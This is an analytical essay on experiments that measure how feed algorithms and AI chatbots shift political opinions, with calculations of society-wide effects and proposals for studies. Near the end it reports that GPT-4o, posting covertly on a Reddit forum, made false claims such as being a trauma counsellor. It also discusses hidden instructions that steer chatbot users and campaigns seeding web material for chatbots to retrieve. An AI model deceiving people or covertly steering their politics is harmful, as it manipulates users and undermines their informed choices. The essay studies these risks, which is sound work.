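A browser extension can't change what people see in a phone app, where most social media use happens. Participants in the three-platform study averaged only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites in the browser with the extension. Stray and colleagues argue that their results therefore understate what a platform could achieve by changing its feed on every device. That is plausible, but phone users may scroll faster or pay less attention, and no experiment has compared feed changes on phones with those in browsers.

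People also have to let strangers' software read their feeds. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment. About 17,000 installed the extension, but many removed it within a week, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. The groups dropped out at similar rates, so the comparison between them is probably fair, but the people who stayed may not resemble other users.

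Piccardi and colleagues narrowed their sample further by accepting only Democrats and Republicans and excluding the roughly one quarter of users whose feeds were less than 5% political. This made an effect easier to find, since the extension can change little in a feed with few political posts. The average effect across all X users would therefore probably be smaller.

### How do these results compare with Meta's?

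| Study | Platform and year | Change and duration | Opinions on issues | Feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm off, 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, 2020 | Fewer posts from like-minded sources, 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Algorithm off, 7 weeks | No detectable change | No detectable change |
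| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Algorithm on, 7 weeks | 0.12 SD to the right | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Fewer or more hostile posts, 1 week | Not reported | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | Five new feeds, 3 to 4 months | Not reported | 0.027 SD less polarized |

The best-supported explanation for the difference between Gauthier and colleagues' main result and Meta's is that only Gauthier and colleagues tested switching the algorithm on. Switching it off did not change political attitudes on X, just as it had not on Facebook and Instagram. The effect on X appeared only when people switched the algorithm on. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political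 positions* (2026), calls the two sets of findings complementary. Facebook's algorithm may have changed people's opinions when they first encountered it, but that is still a guess.

The findings also depend on which questions were asked. Gauthier and colleagues would have found no effect from switching the algorithm on or off if they had asked only about party loyalty and affective polarization. They suggest that people's views on current events are less fixed than their feelings about the parties. That can't fully explain the results, because answers to the same questions about current events didn't change when people switched the algorithm off.

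Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect from reducing exposure to hostile posts. Their extension moved these posts down the feed even when they came from accounts the participant followed, whereas switching off X's algorithm left those accounts in the feed. This fits the idea that the algorithm's influence persists through the accounts people follow. The support is only indirect because Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings about a party, while the other team found effects on opinions about issues.

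The treatments also differed in how much political content they removed. Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw about 158 posts a day, of which roughly 17 were hostile, and the extension removed about 15 of those. Nyhan and colleagues' treatment probably removed only three or four political posts a day from like-minded sources. This difference may explain the different results, but that is a guess, because nobody has tried both treatments on the same platform at the same time. Facebook's chronological feed reduced uncivil content without reducing polarization, but it also showed people more political content, which could have cancelled out a benefit.

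The timing of a survey may matter as much as the change researchers make to the feed. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users how they felt about each political side after reading individual tweets. Tweets chosen by the algorithm made people feel better about their own side and worse about the other than tweets from the chronological feed did. But in Gauthier and colleagues' final survey, seven weeks with X's algorithm had not changed affective polarization. The immediate reactions may fade, though the platform had also changed by the time of Gauthier and colleagues' study.

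Some of the disagreement is only about the threshold for statistical significance. Stray and colleagues' estimate of 0.027 SD is nearly the same as the 0.031 SD that Allcott and colleagues found for leaving Facebook in 2020, which was not significant after they corrected for multiple outcomes. Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes, and their result would also be non-significant under the strictest common correction, which divides the significance threshold by ten. The new study's result on affective polarization is therefore largely consistent with the Meta research, which found that any effect is a few hundredths of an SD.

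The effects in the smaller studies may be overestimates. In an experiment with 500 or 700 people, an estimate must be fairly large to be statistically significant, so significant estimates tend to be too high. The larger three-platform study probably gives a better estimate of the effect a new feed can have in a browser over several months.

Researchers can't tell how much the platform and the year matter, because they can't go back and run the X experiment on Facebook in 2020. Gauthier and colleagues ran that experiment after Elon Musk bought Twitter and about a year before he endorsed Trump, and they warn that the effects depend on the owner's preferences. But they also cite a study that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content long before Musk owned the company. Quattrociocchi suggests that the algorithm promotes whatever gets attention, which in another country or year might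 come from the left.

### Testing chatbots in both directions

A chatbot may have changed people's opinions even if those opinions stay the same after they stop using it. A trial like the one by Zhao and colleagues, in which regular users gave up AI assistants, could therefore find no political effect even if the assistants had influenced users' opinions. Researchers would also need to recruit people who don't yet use a chatbot for political questions and randomly assign some of them to start.

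Researchers could study a chatbot's memory the way Gauthier and colleagues studied X's feeds, by paying users to change a setting. ChatGPT users can switch memory on or off themselves, so researchers would not need OpenAI's permission. They would recruit people who normally have memory on and people who normally have it off, then randomly assign each person to have it on or off for the length of a campaign. Unlike a trial that only switches memory off, this experiment would also show what happens when people start using it.

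With about 1,200 people in the smaller of their two experiments, Gauthier and colleagues could reliably detect an effect of about 0.12 SD. Detecting an effect one-sixth as large, 0.02 SD, would take 36 times as many people, or about 43,000 who normally have memory off, because the sample needed grows with the inverse square of the effect size.

### Following what people do after the conversation

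A chatbot could also have a lasting effect by changing where people get their information. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a ballot measure, the chatbot recommends a campaign group's website, and 50 of them sign up for the group's weekly newsletter. Over the next year, the group would send those 50 people 2,600 emails in total, even if none of them discussed the measure with the chatbot again. Their opinions might stay changed after they had forgotten the conversation.

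A single conversation in a survey gives people little reason to take up new newsletters, accounts or websites, so the follow-ups done so far mostly measure how well the effect lasts on its own. To find out whether such choices prolong the effect, researchers could divide people into three groups. One group would spend two months using a chatbot that recommends sources from one side, another would use it for one month and then switch to a neutral version, and a third would use the neutral version throughout. With participants' consent, the researchers would record which newsletters, accounts and websites the participants took up.

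If the second group's opinions stayed changed after the switch, one possible reason would be the new sources they had added. The researchers could test this by asking a random half of the group to give up those sources. If opinions then moved back only in that half, the sources must have been sustaining the effect. This test would also fill the gap in the X experiment, because the same people would receive the treatment and then lose it.

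### One chatbot in one year

NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics warns that later changes to a platform may invalidate earlier findings about it. Chatbot companies replace their models often, and a new model may write longer answers, refuse different requests or recommend different sources. A result from one version of ChatGPT may not hold for the next version, or for Claude or Gemini at the same time.

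Stray and colleagues tested several changes on several platforms during the same campaign, and a similar design could partly solve the problem for chatbots. Researchers could write a browser extension that works on several companies' chatbot websites. It could add an instruction to each political question, such as a request to present the best argument for each side, and leave the control group's questions unchanged. Participants would keep their usual chatbot and their own conversation history.

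Such an extension would miss people who use chatbots on their phones or by voice. But researchers could repeat a small version of the experiment after each major model release. If the effect changed sharply from one model to the next, even a precise estimate from one campaign would poorly predict the effect in the next.

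## How can individual effects be scaled to a society?

Researchers can estimate how far chatbots move public opinion by multiplying together the share of people reached, the effect on each person, the fraction of that effect that lasts, and how one-sided the persuasion is. With figures from existing studies, average opinion would move by about a third of a point on a 100-point scale if every chatbot argued for the same side, and not at all if they were evenly split. The true effect could be larger or smaller, because this estimate ignores how people, parties and companies react to one another.

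### Multiplying the steps

The calculation extends the one for a single experiment, where the effect of assignment is the share of people who receive a message times the effect on them:

average shift = share reached × effect on those reached × share that lasts × net direction

Net direction is the share of persuasion pushing one way minus the share pushing the other. It is 1 if all conversations favour the same side, 0.2 if they split 60 to 40, and 0 if they split evenly.

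Suppose chatbots reach 8% of adults, the share who told Pew they were using them for election information. Each conversation moves a person 10 points, close to the average that Hackenburg and colleagues found across 707 issues, and 40% of that remains when people vote a month later. If all the persuasion pushes one way, the average shift is:

0.08 × 10 × 0.40 × 1 = 0.32 points

With a 60–40 split the shift is 0.064 points, and with an even split it is zero, even though 8% of adults have changed their opinions a little.

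This is an illustration, not a forecast. Most of Pew's 8% probably never had a conversation in which the chatbot argued for one side. Multiplying averages also assumes the numbers are unrelated. Suppose half the people reached move 16 points but keep only 10% of the change, while the other half move 4 points and keep 70%. The averages are still 10 points and 40%, but the population moves 0.18 points instead of 0.32.

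### Which number matters most?

The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were. The low and high values come from studies described earlier.

| What changes | Low value | Average shift (points) | High value | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share reached | 0.9% (response to an advertisement offering $1 for a chat) | 0.04 | 40% (adults who had used AI for any election information) | 1.6 |
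| Effect on each person | 1.5 points (Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot) | 0.05 | 15.9 points (most persuasive model, training and instructions) | 0.51 |
| Share that lasts | 14% (five to ten months later) | 0.11 | 100% (vote right after the chat) | 0.80 |
| Net direction | 0 (evenly split) | 0 | 1 (all one way) | 0.32 |

Net direction matters most, because it is the only factor that can cancel the whole effect. Reach comes next. Moving from its low to its high estimate multiplies the result by about 44, compared with 11 for the effect on each person and 7 for the share that lasts. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay on online political content, similarly argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as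 persuasive as average ones.

If the first three numbers were all at their high values and all the persuasion were in the same direction, average opinion would move 6.4 points. That combination is unrealistic, since the 40% includes people who asked a single factual question. Contact that reaches many people also tends to be weak. For example, in the eight-week experiment, the chatbot mentioned basic income to 60% of the users it was meant to persuade, but mostly in a sentence or two.

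Economists also do this calculation backwards, starting from a change in the whole population and working out how persuasive the message must have been:

persuasion rate = change in the share who act ÷ (share reached × share who would not have acted anyway)

An election result alone can't show whether a campaign had a small effect on many people or a large effect on a few. Suppose a chatbot campaign raises support for a ballot measure from 40% to 40.5%. If the campaign reached everyone, it persuaded 0.8% of the people who didn't already support the measure. If it reached only 8%, it persuaded about 10% of the non-supporters it reached. Similarly, *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of blame in political rhetoric, reports a persuasion rate of 0.94% if the rhetoric reached everyone it could have reached, and about 9.45% if it reached a tenth of them.

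### What does the calculation leave out?

People who change their minds may talk to others. In a Facebook experiment published by Robert Bond and colleagues in 2012, messages encouraging people to vote also affected the recipients' friends and friends of friends. If a persuaded person's friends together move a fifth as far as she did, and each further circle of friends together moves a fifth as far as the one before, the total effect is 1.25 times the direct one, which would raise the 0.32 points to 0.40.

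Friends can also talk her out of her new opinion. Follow-up surveys already capture this, because participants go back to their ordinary lives before answering again. But the surveys miss any effect on the friends, whom the researchers don't interview.

Parties adapt as well. If one campaign's chatbots win votes, its rivals can copy them, which moves the net effect towards zero. Other reactions can make an effect larger. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that measured a 23% rise in incivility among American politicians and attributed it partly to the positive feedback their uncivil tweets received. If Twitter makes politicians ruder, people who have never used it will be exposed to that rudeness too.

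Campaigns may also try to influence chatbots by filling the web with material for them to find when they search. This would change the answers many people get without the chatbot company intending it. Velez and colleagues think that biased sources could have larger effects than the hidden instructions they tested.

A company that controls a popular chatbot can reach far more people than a campaign and push them all in the same direction. The hidden arguments in the eight-week experiment moved people 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or 1.25 points on a 100-point scale. About half of American adults use chatbots. If half of those people used one company's product and it moved them all by 1.25 points, average opinion would shift by 0.31 points. That is almost exactly the same shift as in the illustration with open conversations, where a much stronger effect reached only 8% of the population.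 The estimate is probably too high for a real attempt to promote one policy, because some users would already support it. The experiment's margin of error also includes zero.

Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared chatbots with expert human persuaders, point out that companies would have this power even if both sides of a contest had equal access to the best models. Each company decides which positions its model will argue for. It could also try to move users left or right in general instead of on a single policy, but Velez and colleagues expect that to be easier to detect, since it would change the answers to many questions.

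Finally, a small average shift can decide a close vote. Suppose a chatbot campaign switches 0.32% of voters from no to yes. (A 0.32-point shift on an attitude scale might switch more or fewer votes.) Each switch removes a no vote and adds a yes vote, so the margin moves by 0.64 percentage points. A measure that would have lost by 50.3% to 49.7% would narrowly pass, but almost any other result would stand.

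### Could small effects add up to a large one?

The experiments inside Facebook and Instagram raised the same problem of scale. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham, an economist who had worked at Facebook and Twitter, argues that the experiments' small results are compatible with a large effect on society. He notes that three of them found effects on affective polarization of less than 0.03 SD. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by 1.1 SD over the past 40 years.

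Cunningham lists six ways in which the experiments differ from the full influence of social media: depth, breadth, duration, timing, category and population. He estimates that they removed only about 15% of the political content a person saw on Facebook (depth). They changed a user's feed but not the feeds of that user's friends and family (breadth). He counts them as lasting a month and a half, although the changes to the feeds lasted three months (duration). Facebook had also sharply reduced partisan content before they began (timing). Category and population can be read as meaning that people use other social media too, and that the people studied may not react like everyone else.

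Taking all this into account, Cunningham guesses that the total effect is 10 or 20 times larger than what the experiments would measure. That gives:

0.03 SD × 10 = 0.3 SD

0.03 SD × 20 = 0.6 SD

Social media would then account for 27% to 55% of the 1.1 SD rise. That is a large share, but it doesn't support his stronger statement that the results are consistent with social media causing the entire increase, which would require a multiplier of about 37. The 0.03 SD is also an upper limit, not a best estimate. If the true effect in the experiments was 0.01 SD, the same multipliers would give only 0.1 to 0.2 SD.

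The experiment in which people left Facebook provides another check. If the effect is proportional to the amount of content removed, removing 100% instead of 15% would make it 6.7 times larger. Depth would then account for most of Cunningham's multiplier, leaving a factor of only 1.5 to 3 for the other five differences. People who left Facebook lost all its content, so their result needs no adjustment for depth. Allcott and colleagues estimated that leaving reduced polarization by 0.031 SD, and multiplying this by 1.5 to 3 gives only 0.05 to 0.09 SD. This check isn't decisive, because six weeks away may undo very little of what years on Facebook did, in which case the factor for duration alone could be much larger than 3.

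Cunningham himself doubts that social media explains most of the rise. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. Partisan arguments also spread through cable television and talk radio, and other countries haven't seen a similar increase. The growth among people without internet access is strong evidence against a direct effect but weaker evidence against an indirect one, since social media could have changed the politicians and television programmes those people watch.

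He also complains that most discussion of the experiments was about whether the changes "have an effect". A more useful question is how large an effect the results allow, and what an effect of that size would mean over many years.

His list applies to chatbots too, but some corrections raise the estimate and others lower it. Effects from experiments that slightly change a Facebook feed may have to be scaled up, because those experiments remove only a small part of what people see. Effects from survey experiments with chatbots mostly have to be scaled down, because those experiments give everyone a long conversation that few people would otherwise have had. Cunningham's multiplier of 10 or 20 therefore doesn't apply to a 10-point effect from one assigned chat.

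### Why can experiments on individuals miss social effects?

Bak-Coleman and colleagues go further than Cunningham and argue that no multiplier can reliably turn effects on individuals into effects on a society. They compare society to a power grid. Suppose researchers increase the demand for electricity at a few randomly chosen substations. The rest of the grid compensates, nothing fails, and the researchers conclude that high demand is harmless. If they increase demand at enough substations, the whole grid goes dark, including the substations in the control group, so the researchers again find no difference between the groups and conclude that demand has no effect.

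Sharing information can have a similar effect. In an experiment, a person assigned a chronological Facebook feed still sees posts that her friends found through the algorithm and shared, so the algorithm has influenced both groups being compared. To avoid this, researchers would have to assign whole networks of friends to the same feed. The problem is probably smaller for chatbots because the conversations are private, but people can still repeat what a chatbot told them.

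Removing a cause may also fail to reverse its effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, who stop for a week. Their fluency will barely change, but that doesn't mean the app taught them nothing. The experiment on X fits this argument, since switching the algorithm on moved opinions and switching it off did not move them back.

Short experiments can even get the direction of a long-term effect wrong. Smokers who quit are often irritable and gain weight in the first two weeks, so a brief trial could make smoking look beneficial. Similarly, if people who give up a chatbot feel less informed for a week and then start reading newspapers again, a one-week trial would miss their return to newspapers.

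These arguments show why a null result among individual users can't settle a question about society, but not that any effect it missed is large. Society can also dampen a change, as the grid does when demand rises at only a few substations. Rival campaigns or sceptical friends could dampen the effect of chatbot persuasion.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues want researchers to combine experiments, observations of whole populations and mathematical models, because each method depends on different assumptions. Their example is X's Community Notes, in which users add fact-checks to misleading posts. Experiments had shown that such labels make people less likely to share a post. Researchers put that reduction into a model of how posts spread, fitted to data from the 2020 American election. The model predicted that the notes would hardly change how much misinformation people saw, because posts from influential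 accounts spread widely before anyone labels them. Later observations confirmed that the notes came too late to reduce engagement significantly.

Researchers could estimate the effect of a chatbot conversation from survey experiments and get the number and timing of conversations from company records. They could then build a model that also includes how people influence one another and how campaigns respond. They would test its predictions against election results or opinion polls. The model might still be wrong, but others could see its assumptions and change them.

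Bak-Coleman and colleagues also think researchers spend too much effort on whether society would be better off without social media, since nobody is going to remove it. They would rather test particular features that a company or regulator could change. For chatbots, that would mean studying memory or how a chatbot answers voting questions, instead of the effect of AI on democracy as a whole.

### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

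Campaigns have begun using chatbots to contact voters. CBS News describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters. Such chatbots work from material the campaign has approved. They can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about, and they sometimes try to change voters' minds.

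NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in political texting expect AI to transform campaigns, while others say political texts are annoying and limited with or without AI.

Low response rates support the sceptics. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to the chatbot. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At these rates, a campaign that texts 100,000 voters would get 1,700 replies, and 170 to 340 people would stay for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied shifted by 10 points, average opinion among the 100,000 would move only 0.17 points, and about 0.07 points would remain after a month.

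A chatbot could help a campaign without persuading the people it texts. NPR reports that campaigns use what they learn about voters from the chatbots to shape later messages. If 1,700 replies show that voters care more about hospital closures than taxes, the candidate can talk about hospitals in speeches and advertisements that reach everyone. The calculation above does not include this benefit.

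### How worried are researchers about AI persuasion?

Hackenburg and colleagues write that their results have "significant implications for political communication". They expect AI to make skilled advocacy widely available to people and organizations. Rich companies, campaigns and governments could benefit most, because they can more easily get and use the best systems. But cheap persuasion might also help small charities and local activists compete with better-funded opponents. Whether voters end up better informed depends partly on what AI replaces, since much ordinary political advocacy is already selective or misleading.

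They also recognize that AI persuasion has limited reach, because messaging services can block automated accounts, people have limited attention, and long conversations like those in the experiments are hard to reproduce without paying people to have them. Most of the effect had disappeared when they surveyed people again, so they think the effect's importance may depend on how often people talk with AI.

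Simon gives more weight to the limits on attention, and says that changing an opinion someone already holds is even harder than getting noticed. He thinks the same obstacles will restrict both political manipulation and good uses, such as helping people quit smoking.

Tadepalli is more sceptical and concludes that success in studies does not translate into real-world persuasion. He calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention and treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source. He cites as evidence the midterms and foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on such operations, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Many of the operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

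Other evidence from outside surveys is less reassuring. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly let GPT-4o post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Its accounts were more successful than about 98% of the forum's users. Their posts also included lies, such as a claim to be a trauma counsellor, which most researchers wouldn't allow from their chatbots. Experiments that follow ethical rules may therefore underestimate what a dishonest campaign could achieve. But the forum's users had asked for opposing arguments, so the experiment didn't test whether AI can get the attention of people who haven't asked for them.

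Linch nevertheless gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and judges AI's overall persuasive ability to be between an ordinary person's and a typical professional's. This judgement covers many skills, including building relationships and attracting attention, so it doesn't contradict the finding that AI is more persuasive than experts in text conversations.

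Velez and colleagues think survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, and that a company would struggle to persuade people both effectively and secretly just by changing a chatbot's instructions. But they write that their findings "do not suggest that AI persuasion is harmless". Opportunities for persuasion could grow as people use chatbots in more parts of their daily lives.

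These positions differ more on how many people will talk to chatbots and who will control what the chatbots say than on what happens in a conversation. The disagreement is therefore hard to resolve with more survey experiments.

### Would anyone notice an effect on an election?

Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had changed many minds in the midterms, the side using them most should have done better than the polls predicted. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. Yet Democrats did about four points better than the polls predicted in key races.

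This is good evidence that the advertisements didn't produce a huge late swing, but we can learn little from it about smaller effects. If the advertisements had moved votes by 0.3 points, a four-point polling error would have hidden it. Republicans might also have done worse without them. Polls taken during a campaign already include anyone who has changed their mind by then, so comparing them with the result can reveal only later persuasion.

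The advertisements are also a poor test of chatbots. AI may make an advertisement cheaper to produce, but viewers can't ask it questions or get replies to their objections. Even if chatbots had persuaded many voters, equal efforts by both parties would have cancelled out in the overall result. OpenAI's reports of failed influence operations are incomplete because they omit any operation that persuades people without being discovered.

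The absence of a visible effect is evidence only against effects large enough to see. A technology that could swing national elections by five or ten points would be hard to miss, especially if only one party had it. An effect of 0.32 points, as in the illustration, would be almost impossible to see in a national result.

Campaigns could look for smaller effects by experimenting on places instead of individuals. They could text voters in a random half of the precincts, the small areas in which officials count votes, and compare the election results with those in the other half. The comparison would include voters who ignored the messages and neighbours who only heard about them, and it would not depend on survey answers.

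Even this design would need to be very large. If the vote in each precinct typically differed by 3 percentage points from what earlier elections would predict, researchers would need nearly 10,000 precincts to reliably detect a change of 0.17 points. They would also miss any effect that spread evenly across the country, such as a change in what television news covers, because it would reach both groups of precincts.
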